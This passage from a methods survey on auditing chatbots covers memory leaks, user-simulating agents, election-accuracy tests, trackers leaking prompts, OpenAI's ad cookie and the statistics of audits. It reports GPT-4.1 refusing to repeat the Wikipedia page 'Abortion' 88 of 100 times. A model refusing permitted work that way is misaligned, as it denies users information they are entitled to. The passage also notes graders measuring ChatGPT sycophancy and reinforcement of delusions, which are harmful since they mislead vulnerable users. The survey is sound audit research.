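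A user who relies on ChatGPT's memory page would see only about half of what ChatGPT can recall. Asking ChatGPT once is no better, because although it revealed 71% of the attributes at least once in reply to specific questions, only 35% of its answers contained the attribute in question. The wording also matters. In one case, Copilot said it did not know the user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to a different kind of prompt.

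On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages did. Much of that gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, which displayed no stored attributes. Claude's page showed as many as its answers did. When an attribute appears in an answer but not on the page, an outsider cannot tell whether it came from a hidden memory or from a deleted chat that the vendor had not yet fully removed. A second test a few weeks later would help separate these explanations.

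The results after deletion are the most worrying for users, but they are uneven. ChatGPT still revealed details such as health problems and drug use. For Copilot, deletion made almost no difference in accounts that had mentioned the details in passing, but in accounts that had pasted them in, the share of revealing answers fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. This is hard to explain if Copilot handles deletion the same way for every account. Claude's 0.6% may be just grading error, since the grading model disagreed with human labels about 1% of the time. Claude and Gemini did reveal more after deletion in the accounts with pasted text, at 5.0% and 7.9%.

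Pasted text containing words such as "remember" raised the share of attributes stored from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. For Replika, the published averages imply a fall of about 12 points.

The team also tested whether memories could reach other people. Of the five, only Gemini would send emails on its own during the study. Its emails disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation that produced the email. The researchers designed the prompts to trigger such leaks, so the result shows that leaks can happen but not how often they happen in everyday use.

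All of these percentages come from two invented people with free accounts. The roughly 60,000 messages make the percentages for those two more precise, but they cannot show what the results would be for a paid account or a very different person.

### Letting an AI play the user

A script that likes every beauty video and skips everything else is a crude imitation of a person. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4o control 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

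The team wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Twenty served as a baseline. In each of three other groups of 20, the team changed the age, gender or location that X could see, while GPT-4o continued to play the same person. The team could therefore change an account's visible age without changing the persona's character. Age and behaviour are much harder to separate in real users.

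X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the feed of followed accounts. Changing a persona's visible age, gender or location made little difference on average, but seemed to affect some personas in different directions. There were about twice as many significant effects for individual personas as chance would produce, so roughly half may be flukes.

GPT-4o may imitate a conservative pensioner badly, but its mistakes should not create differences between the groups because they affect all 80 copies equally. Claims about what real conservative pensioners see on X still depend on how well GPT-4o imitates them.

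Agents are harder to use on a chatbot because they have to write the user's messages as well as react to what they see. If two agents receive slightly different first replies, their second messages will differ too. *FORGETMENOT* avoided this by having a language model write both sides of each practice conversation in advance. The invented user's messages stayed the same whatever the real chatbot replied, which makes the comparison fairer but the conversation less natural. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kimi K2 wrote the user's messages and could respond to what ChatGPT said. That approach suits studies of how a conversation escalates, but each condition needs many conversations to average out the differences.

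### Tests by journalists and campaign groups

Journalists and campaign groups often run smaller audits, some by hand. McQue (2026) reported on two such tests for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published on 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections. NPR tested five chatbots itself, and four produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

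In the other test, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for a non-profit, asked seven products real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, which could keep someone from voting. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

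The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Only 5.9% of the answers contained mistakes that could mislead a voter, for example about which day to vote. AI Forensics had earlier found errors in 30% of Bing Chat's answers, but that study asked about different countries and covered more than how to vote, so these figures don't show that chatbots have since become twice as accurate.

Even a modest test can require thousands of prompts. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) wrote 20 prompts for each of ten states and used them in English and Spanish, which makes 400 prompts per chatbot and 2,400 for the six it tested. That total allows only one answer per prompt from each chatbot. ISD can still compare chatbots or languages across many answers, but a single wrong answer about Arizona may not recur if someone asks again.

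Repeated audits can show changes over time, as long as the product stays similar enough to compare. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests 11 chatbots every quarter. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. Google changed its product in the middle of another study, *AI and Elections*, by the democracy group States United. Around 2 February 2026, it replaced some written AI summaries with lists of links, especially for questions about elections, so the researchers could no longer score those replies for accuracy in the same way. They asked Google's AI why this had happened, but its explanation is weak evidence because a chatbot may not know why its vendor changed the page.

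*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A few clear examples are enough to show that a failure like this exists, but measuring how often it happens takes many more.

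### How long the questions take

Automated questioning saves labour but can still take days. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared APIs and websites using 1,458 test items, each run five times, for a total of 7,290 prompts for one system. At their limit of 150 prompts every three hours, a single queue needs just over six days without a break. At the same rate, collecting one answer to each of AI Forensics' 11,164 prompts would take more than nine days.

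Comparing different kinds of user multiplies the work. Running the same 7,290 prompts as a teenager and as an adult in each of three countries means running 43,740 prompts, which would occupy one queue for 36 days. The vendor might well update the model during that time. A team that ran all the teenage accounts first could mistake the update for an effect of age, so it should alternate between the teenage and adult accounts or run them at the same time, as Solarova and colleagues did.

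Using more accounts makes an audit faster, but it puts more load on the vendor and makes the accounts more likely to be noticed as bots. Vendors' usage limits can slow an audit. The software in *FORGETMENOT* ran for about 400 hours, or roughly 17 days nonstop, but the work took two months, partly because of these limits.

The easiest way to save time is to ask fewer questions. A team interested in age could drop two of the three countries and use the time for repeat runs, which it needs anyway to tell a real difference from chance.

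### What an invented user lacks

Real people's accounts have longer and more varied histories than any scripted account. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts were new and reflected only one interest, unlike a typical teenager's. Most tests of how well language models personalise also rely on invented data, according to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026).

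Researchers can test fixed prompts on real accounts by asking the account holders to enter them. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies. The other four were test questions on medicine and ethics.

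The researchers sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time through the API, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. Answers varied more in real accounts on all nine recommendation questions. On one of the medical questions, answers in real accounts included all four possible choices, some of which never appeared through the API. The researchers had deliberately picked test questions on which the models already gave varying answers, so answers to most factual questions would probably vary less.

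Memory and past chats may explain only part of the difference, because the participants used the chatbot websites and the researchers used the API. If the team had also sent the prompts from new accounts on the same websites, it could have separated the effect of the user's history from that of the website.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried imitating users through the API in three ways: adding a random chat history from WildChat, adding only the parts of such a history most relevant to the question, or adding a short description of the user. Answers varied less than in real accounts with either kind of history, but tended to vary more with the description. A WildChat history is usually a single conversation, which makes it a poor substitute for years of using ChatGPT. Varied answers are also not necessarily realistic, because invented users could get as wide a range of restaurant tips as real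 people but different tips.

The imitations did reveal some behaviour that the bare model had not shown. When the team asked GPT-4o mini 514 benchmark questions with borrowed histories, 23% of the questions drew at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. Scores also differed between simulated users by about as much as the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking.

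Real accounts are too slow for most of this work. Participants in a pilot dropped out when the survey was longer, so the researchers limited it to 13 prompts. With 800 participants, that allowed at most 10,400 answers. The researchers also could not reasonably ask participants to delete their ChatGPT memory or paste in a stranger's medical history. Test accounts are better for experiments like those in *FORGETMENOT*.

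Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that other researchers use answers from real accounts to calibrate simulated users. A team could ask the chatbot a few questions through both real and test accounts, then keep the kind of test account whose answers come closest to those from real accounts. The team would have to repeat the comparison whenever a vendor changed how its chatbot remembers users, as OpenAI did in 2026.

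## Inspecting what the chat page sends to other companies

Researchers also use test accounts for traffic inspection, to find out which other companies receive a conversation. Suppose ChatGPT gives Anna's question about her friend the title "Lithium during pregnancy". If the page runs a script from Google or Meta that reports page titles, that company learns what Anna asked about.

Such scripts, known as trackers, are common across the web. Website owners add them to count visitors, find faults or measure whether advertisements work. The page title on a chatbot's website often summarises a private question, whereas on a shop's website it usually names a product.

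### Three ways to watch the traffic

The simplest tool is the browser's network log. Chrome's developer tools list every request a page makes, with its web address, its contents and any cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser to recognise it later. Jazlan and colleagues used this log to test 20 chatbots in April 2026. They decoded and decompressed the recorded data, then searched it for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the test user's name and email address. They also searched for hashes, scrambled versions of values such as email addresses. A hash hides an email address from a casual reader, but the same email address always produces the same hash, so companies can use it to recognise a person.

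An intercepting proxy is a program that sits between an app and the internet. The auditor sets up their own device to trust the proxy, which decrypts each message, records it and sends it on. This works for phone apps, which have no network log that a user can open. Some apps reject the proxy's certificate, so the auditor also has to modify the app.

A modified browser, like the one Bekos and colleagues used to log what scripts do, can also show what triggered a transmission. On nine chatbot sites that leaked conversations, the team ran separate sessions for sending a prompt, opening an earlier chat and deleting a chat. On most of the sites, they also ran separate sessions for scrolling and for clicking an unrelated button. Six sites leaked the prompt or the chat's title as soon as the user sent a prompt. All nine leaked a title when the user opened an earlier chat. On Writesonic, deleting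 a chat also sent its title to Google Analytics.

In these sessions, an auditor who stopped after the first reply would have found no leak on QuillBot, Manus or ChatOn. Judging by the logs, many of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Most trackers on these sites read the page title as they would on a news site. You.com put the user's whole prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that recorded the address also received the prompt.

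### An earlier audit of browser assistants

Two members of Jazlan's team had already used traffic inspection on AI browser assistants, extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested the ten most popular. Nine generated answers on a server, so they had to send it material from the user's browser. Like the research extensions that copy a chatbot's reply stream, the assistants had access to far more than they needed.

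Several assistants sent the entire page. Merlin also sent what users typed into forms, including a social security number entered on the US tax authority's website, and collected medical records from a university health portal.

An assistant has to read a page to summarise it, so sending the page to the assistant's own server may be part of the service. But Merlin also sent users' questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, which had no part in answering them. The later chatbot studies concentrate on this second kind of transmission, to other companies.

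### Three studies and their counts

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, September 2026) examined the websites of nine AI services and the Android apps of eight of them. Bekos and colleagues published the largest study in October, based on tests in May. The three chatbot studies differ too much in design to compare their headline numbers.

| | Jazlan and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
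|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 20 popular chatbots | Nine services on the web, eight of them also on Android | 25 general chatbots and 17 for education, health or law |
| Test | One sensitive prompt | Comparison of consent choices, subscriptions and access settings | Two prompts in separate chats, then switching between the chats |
| Recipients counted | Any company other than the vendor | Third parties, including advertising and tracking services | Analytics, advertising and tracking companies |
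| Main results | 17 contacted a third party; 15 sent a chat's address or identifier; three sent conversation text to a recording service | Six websites and three apps disclosed material such as chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots | 21 leaked complete titles, and nine of those also leaked complete prompts |

The figure of 17 out of 20 includes any contact with an outside company, even one that only supplies a map or handles payments. Bekos and colleagues excluded such services and counted a platform only if a tracker received the whole title or prompt. Their finding of 21 out of 42 is therefore more serious, even though the share is lower.

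The studies can be compared more directly on whether other companies received the prompt itself. In April, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent both the prompt and parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits so that a website's owner can replay them. Kimi used the prompt as the chat's title, and the title reached Google. Bekos and colleagues tested all four platforms, but only Kimi is among the nine that leaked prompts in May. The other eight of those nine were not in the April sample.

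Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn may have changed their pages between the two tests. The search methods may also explain the difference. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for the original text and versions encoded for web addresses. A search like that can miss text inside a compressed recording.

The October count is also slightly inconsistent, because it includes iAsk twice among the 21 leaking platforms but apparently only once in the total of 42. Bekos and colleagues list iAsk under education and its companion mode under health, and both leaked. Counting each product once gives 20 that leaked titles and eight that leaked prompts. The companion mode is the only one of the seven health tools they list as leaking, so the study does not show that health chatbots in general leak conversations.

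The paper's reviewers were concerned about the small number of sessions. One recording of a prompt going to Google is enough to prove that leak, but a platform that appeared clean might have triggered a tracker in another session. The team also accepted every request for consent to tracking and tested only from the eastern United States. Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers start only after the user accepts non-essential cookies, so people who refuse them may be exposed to fewer leaks.

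Private chats seem to help. Jazlan and colleagues tested seven chatbots in private or temporary mode and saw no conversation content or user identity reach a third party. Their project page lists 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain in normal chats and only 13 in private ones, but the normal-chat count covers all 20 chatbots rather than just those seven, so the real reduction is smaller than it looks. None of the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity had a private mode to test.

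### Linking a conversation to a person

A chat title is more revealing if the recipient also knows who wrote the prompt. For 15 of the 21 leaking platforms in the October study, the same company received both the conversation and the user's email address, sometimes as a hash. The evidence linking the two varies by platform. Three platforms, including the legal assistant AI Lawyer, sent both in the same request. Another five sent them separately but with a shared identifier, such as a cookie.

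The researchers found no shared identifier on the remaining seven. The company could perhaps match the two by the user's internet address, but the recordings do not show that this would work reliably. Large companies have more opportunities to combine data because they receive it from many chatbots. Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70% of the tracker traffic from the 25 general chatbots.

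Leaking a chat's address exposes the chat only if others can open the address. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) announced in May that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity used trackers that could expose data about conversations. The blogger ndurner objected in *LeakyLM* that a tracker could have used the address to read the chat only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The IMDEA researchers had acknowledged that they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

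The objection is fair for ChatGPT and Claude, where the address alone did not give outsiders access. But a title such as "Lithium during pregnancy" can reveal the sensitive part even if nobody opens the chat. Oliveira and colleagues later reported that several providers had made entire conversations available to anyone with the link.

Publicity and private warnings can lead vendors to fix these leaks. Before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation data. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the team contacted it. The published lists of leaking platforms are therefore already partly out of date.

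### OpenAI's advertising cookie

In the chatbot studies, data about a conversation went from the chatbot to other companies. In September 2026, the security researcher Buchodi described data going the other way, from shops and other websites to OpenAI, in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026). Buchodi traced a cookie called `__obi` on an Android phone, using two separate methods to capture the traffic.

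When the phone opened ChatGPT's website, the page created a random identifier and requested a token from OpenAI's server. The server returned a signed token that contained the identifier and a code for the user's account. The page passed this token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stored the identifier in the browser as a cookie that lasts a year.

Companies that advertise on ChatGPT can put OpenAI's measurement code, called a pixel, on their own websites. When the phone's browser loaded such a site, it fetched the code from OpenAI and sent the cookie with the request. OpenAI therefore received an identifier it had already tied to a ChatGPT account, along with information about the page the user was viewing. The phone's browser sent OpenAI the same identifier from 12 commercial sites, including Wayfair, Coursera and HelloFresh.

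Buchodi also checked requests that might have contradicted this account. The request for the pixel's settings included no cookie. On the same pages, the browser blocked OpenAI's other cookies, and only `__obi` had the setting that allows a cookie to be sent from one company's site to another's. This is good evidence that OpenAI designed the cookie to work across websites.

But nobody outside OpenAI has seen its servers connect a shop visit to a ChatGPT account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that Buchodi acknowledges not observing this last step directly, although the headline of Buchodi's analysis presents it as fact. The token makes it very likely that OpenAI could make the connection, since OpenAI's own server put the account code and the identifier side by side. The traffic cannot show whether OpenAI kept that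 pairing, added the visit to a profile or used it to choose an advertisement. OpenAI might, for instance, only count how many people buy something after seeing an advertisement.

The cookie also does not reach every user. Only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token, and the cookie does not work on iPhones, where every browser blocks its type. Users who are not logged in can still get a token. Of 932 tokens that Buchodi decoded, 196 belonged to such users, and each of those carried an anonymous code in place of an account.

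Website owners may not be able to rely on the pixel's consent setting to honor a visitor's refusal of tracking. According to OpenAI's documentation, the pixel treats visitors as having consented unless the website sets consent to false or the pixel finds an earlier refusal. Setting consent to false stops the pixel from reporting what visitors do. But the browser has to download the pixel before the setting can take effect, and the download request can already carry the cookie.

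In *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself*, Schipper (2026) confirmed this using two test pages, an imitation cookie and a local server in place of OpenAI's. The page that set consent to false still sent the cookie. The page that waited for the visitor to click "accept" before loading the pixel sent nothing. The test shows how a browser with default settings behaves, but it didn't use a real ChatGPT account.

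On 14 September, before publishing, Buchodi asked OpenAI why its cookie policy lists `__obi` as an analytics cookie, and whether people who allow analytics but refuse marketing still receive it. OpenAI Support replied that it would share the observations internally, but answered neither question. All the decoded tokens recorded that the user had allowed analytics, which suggests that refusing marketing alone does not stop the cookie.

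Matched test accounts could provide some evidence of whether OpenAI uses shop visits to choose advertisements. Researchers could visit a running-shoe shop that uses the pixel with one group of accounts but not with an otherwise identical group, then compare the advertisements that ChatGPT shows to each. If ChatGPT consistently showed the first group more shoe advertisements, OpenAI would probably be using the visits. If both groups got the same advertisements, OpenAI might still be storing the visits or using them in other ways.

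### Data that moves between servers

In every study of this kind, a recording made on the user's device can prove that the browser sent certain data to a certain company, but not what the company did with it. It also cannot prove that nobody else received the data, because the vendor's servers can pass it on without involving the browser.

ChatGPT was one of the sites where Jazlan and colleagues saw analytics data going to the vendor's own address. The data contained fields related to Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services, but the team could not see whether OpenAI forwarded it to them. If a vendor removes a tracker from its page but sends the same titles from its servers, the browser's traffic looks the same as if the sharing had stopped. The removal of trackers by ChatGPT and Grok therefore does not prove that they stopped sharing data.

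A result of zero third parties can also mean different things. In the April study, Gemini and Duck.ai, a chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, both contacted none. But Gemini sent its page titles to Google Analytics, and this counted as internal traffic because Google owns both Gemini and Google Analytics.

Vendors' documents sometimes disclose data sharing that a recording might miss. OpenAI says in its help centre that, to promote its products, it gives social networks and large advertising platforms cookie identifiers, internet addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers. It says these partners can match the identifiers to people's accounts on their services.

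Some privacy policies leave out data sharing that a recording of the page's traffic reveals. Those of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some of the companies that receive user data, but none mentioned Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations.

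## How far the measurements can be trusted

A single recording can prove that a chatbot's page sent a prompt to Microsoft. Most audits make broader claims, for example that a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 6% of health questions. Such a claim can go wrong in four ways. Running the same test again might give 3% (reliability). The test might count blunt answers as unsafe (validity). The people who asked the questions might differ from other users (representativeness). The vendor might change the product a month later (stability).

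### Running the same test twice

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. The more often this happens, the lower the test–retest agreement.

Suppose that a chatbot answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and that one run does not affect another. Both runs are right with probability pᵢ² and both are wrong with probability (1 − pᵢ)². Agreement on that question is the sum of the two, which simplifies to 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging over all the questions gives:

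agreement = mean of [pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²] = 1 − 2 × mean of [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The quantity pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score. It is 0 if the chatbot always or never gets the question right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the chatbot is right half the time.

Wang and colleagues measured 96.9% agreement through the API and 94.8% on the websites. These figures imply average variances of (1 − 0.969)/2 = 0.0155 and (1 − 0.948)/2 = 0.026, so a gap of 2.1 percentage points in agreement corresponds to a variance about two-thirds higher on the websites.

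An average variance of 0.026 could mean that the chatbots had a 97% chance of getting each question right, or that they had a 50% chance on about one question in ten and always got the same result on the rest. Only the scores for individual questions can show which is true.

The variance also shows how much a total score can move by chance. For a 200-question test run once, the standard error is √(0.026/200), or 1.1 percentage points, so two runs on an unchanged product could easily differ by two points. Averaging five runs, as Wang and colleagues did, cuts the standard error to 0.5 points.

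Answers can have high agreement and still be wrong. On the website, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11.6% of the expert-knowledge questions right, although its agreement was 94.0%.

### No harmful replies in 300 conversations

Suppose an audit finds no harmful reply in 300 independent conversations. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the audit can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives about the same limit.

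Much lower rates still matter for a product with more than 900 million weekly users. If one user in 100,000 received a harmful reply each week, that would be 9,000 people. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations with no harmful replies.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every harmful reply. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles to 2%. And if the 300 conversations all started with the same prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt.

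A unanimous result from a few attempts doesn't rule out exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate the passage on ethnic nationalism in all 15 of Scarso and colleagues' attempts on the website, but that result is consistent with the model answering up to 18% of the time.

### What the audit of Amazon's Rufus measured

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey and colleagues tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gives worse service to people who write in certain dialects of English. They first examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to study dialect bias in language models. It pairs tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' rewrites in standard American English.

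The crowdworkers had instructions to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and keep nearly all swear words, but some removed swear words too. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewritten version. If a model responds worse to the originals, it may be reacting to the swearing or informality, so the test may not measure dialect bias at all.

The earlier tests were also unlike normal use. In one, researchers told a model that a tweet's author had committed a crime and asked it to choose between life in prison and the death penalty. For Rufus, the team started with shopping questions that Amazon had published and rewrote them in five dialects using Multi-VALUE, a program based on linguists' records of English dialects. They then made every version less formal in steps, by removing capitals and punctuation and adding typos, to separate the effect of dialect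 from that of formality. They typed all 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand.

Rufus made significantly more errors when the prompts were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English. One clear cause was a missing "is". Rufus gave wrong answers to 6 of the 108 prompts (6%) worded like "Is this jacket machine washable?" It failed on 25 of the 36 (69%) worded like "This jacket machine washable?", searching for other products instead of answering. Because the prompts were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the missing verb caused the failures. But the 36 prompts are variations on far fewer questions, so the 69% is less precise than it looks.

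The results describe how Rufus handles text written by a program. Real speakers of these dialects may write differently when they shop, so Harvey and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof of bias against the speakers. Multi-VALUE also left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect is weak evidence that its speakers get equal service.

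The team also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt they had found online. The copy's replies matched the real Rufus's more than 90% of the time on whether they expressed uncertainty. But if each chatbot had expressed uncertainty in a random 5% of its replies, they would still have matched about 90% of the time.

### When graders disagree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement and corrects for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides this difference by the largest value it could have had. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

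In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants graded the same ChatGPT replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 on whether ChatGPT had suggested outside help, but only 0.48 on whether it had reinforced a delusion, 0.20 on sycophancy and 0.13 on harmful advice. Deciding where friendliness becomes flattery is much harder than recognising a suggestion to call a crisis line.

The assistants also sometimes gave the same passage different labels. One often marked a passage as reinforcing a delusion when the other marked it as harmful advice. The study's total for harmful behaviour is therefore more reliable than its figure for harmful advice alone.

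GPT-5 also graded the replies. Its ratings of how strong each behaviour was correlated at about 0.5 with each assistant's ratings, while the assistants' ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other. GPT-5's ratings may have been less erratic without being more accurate, since a grader can apply a mistaken standard consistently. GPT-5 was also grading replies from ChatGPT-5, and it may favour answers that resemble its own.

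Even an accurate grader can greatly overestimate how common a rare problem is. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies would be harmless.

To detect such errors, people need to check both the replies that the software flagged and those it did not. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* checked only flagged replies. Similarly, on eight of their nine benchmarks, Wang and colleagues reviewed only answers that their software had marked wrong or could not read, so they would have missed any wrong answer it had accepted.

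It also helps if the people checking do not know what the software decided. In the health study, one of the researchers labelled the topics of 100 messages without seeing the software's labels, and the researcher's labels matched 82% of the software's.

### Errors in capturing and counting

Errors in recording can look like chatbot behaviour. Wang and colleagues' software waited for two signs on the page that a reply was complete, then saved the whole page. If a reply was still unfinished after ten minutes, the software asked the question again in a new conversation. Asking again is reasonable, but the questions that make a chatbot stall may also be the ones it answers badly, so auditors should report how often they did this.

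Wang and colleagues could not score 71 of their 102,048 replies, too few to affect the results. Unscored replies matter more when a chatbot often refuses to answer. If it declines 50 of 100 election questions and gets 10 of the others wrong, its error rate is 10% when refusals are counted and 20% when they are left out.

Stored conversations can contain errors as well. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) draws on a database with 725,219 rows, some of which join unrelated topics into one conversation. A researcher who overlooked this might mistake a jump between topics for a shopper changing her mind. The study therefore analyses only the first reply in each of the 12,178 rows it selected.

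Real users also raise several topics in one chat. In their study of how people struggle with AI answers, Wang, Bilal and Zaman split long chats wherever a longer prompt shared no uncommon words with the previous one. They may have missed some of these struggles, because a user who rephrased a question in entirely new words would seem to have started a new topic.

### 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people

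Conversations from the same donor tend to be similar, so the 202,590 conversations in the four-country collection of ChatGPT histories hold less information than the same number of independent conversations would. The design effect measures this loss. If each person contributes m conversations, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same person. Donors contributed an average of 162 conversations, so assuming a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 161 × 0.05, or about 9. The collection is then as informative as roughly 22,400 independent conversations, and margins of error are three times as wide as they would be if all the conversations were independent.

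The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the right value depends on the research question. The collection would be equivalent to about 77,700 independent conversations if the correlation were 0.01, and about 6,100 if it were 0.20. For a trait that hardly varies within a person, such as native language, it would be equivalent to little more than 1,252 independent conversations, one per donor.

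Unequal contributions further reduce the effective number of independent conversations. If the standard deviation of conversations per donor equalled the mean, the design effect at a correlation of 0.05 would be about 17, leaving the equivalent of about 11,800 independent conversations. Donated chats can also vary greatly in length. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses 47 transcripts from the companion app Replika, with a mean length of 564 turns but a median of only 30. A few very long transcripts contain most of the text, so the study bases its analysis of conversations on the 47 transcripts rather than their 26,000 turns.

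Researchers also have to decide whether to count conversations, which shows how often a problem occurs, or people, which shows how many users it reached. In the health study, about one in five health conversations contained a high-risk reply, but more than half of the users in each country had received at least one.

These calculations don't measure how closely the donors resemble other users. With 22,400 independent conversations, the margin of error for a share of 20% is about half a percentage point, so differences between donors and other users are probably a larger source of error. Researchers can correct for some known differences. For example, 47.8% of the ChatGPT donors studied by Sehgal and colleagues were from the United States, compared with 24.0% of their survey participants, so researchers could give the American donors less weight. But weighting can't make up for the missing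 conversations of people who were too embarrassed to donate.

Studies that share donors also cannot confirm each other's results for a wider population. Zaman and Hoque started with the same 1,252 people as the health study and kept 1,057 of them. If both studies find that people tell ChatGPT a great deal about their health, that may still be true only of those donors.

People may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. A volunteer with an extension might use her phone instead to ask about a rash, or not ask at all. Donated histories mostly avoid this problem, so researchers could estimate the effect by also asking extension users for their exported histories and comparing the topics before and after installation. They would also need a comparison group without the extension, since people's use of chatbots changes anyway.

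### Hidden experiments and silent updates

Vendors run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. To check for this, Wang and colleagues gave the same 200 questions about social bias to three ChatGPT accounts. The accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the study's average gap between the API and the websites, so the check could miss an effect of that size.

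An audit with three test accounts is also likely to miss a vendor's small experiments. If a vendor gives a new version to 5% of users at random, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three accounts gets it. An auditor would need about 60 accounts to raise that chance to 95%.

An unannounced update affects everyone, but its effects can be hard to distinguish from random variation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks models through the API to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages and records refusals. It runs the test every two weeks with the same version of each page, so edits to Wikipedia cannot cause a change in refusals.

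In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% about a week later. OpenAI had not announced a change. GPT-5's increase came from two pages, each tested once, so it could have been due to chance.

The team then sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model openly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided doing so the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, a single test will show no refusal one time in four.

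Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably increased. The repeated tests support this, although the team had no similar set of tests from before the change. The tests cannot show why it happened. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication that same week, but the timing may be a coincidence.

Auditors can watch for such changes by sending the same few prompts from every account several times a day. If the answers change in only one account, the vendor may be running an experiment, but if they change in all the accounts at once, an update is more likely.

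### Existence, frequency and cause

The table shows which claims each method can support. A claim about cause requires a comparison in which only one thing differs.

| Method | Does the behaviour exist? | How common is it? | What causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Yes, if the saved page shows the reply | Among the volunteers, in the browsers it records | Only for changes that the researcher assigns at random |
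| Donated history | Yes, including in models the vendor has since retired | Among the donors, in the chats they kept | Rarely; following the same people over time rules out a change in who uses the chatbot |
| Scripted test account | Yes, for the prompts tested | How often a prompt produces the behaviour, not how often real users see it | For what the researcher controls, such as the user's stated age, but not which hidden part of the product responded |
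| Traffic inspection | Yes, for data that leaves the device | In the test sessions only | Which action on the page triggered the transmission, but not what the recipient did with the data |

### What a report should record

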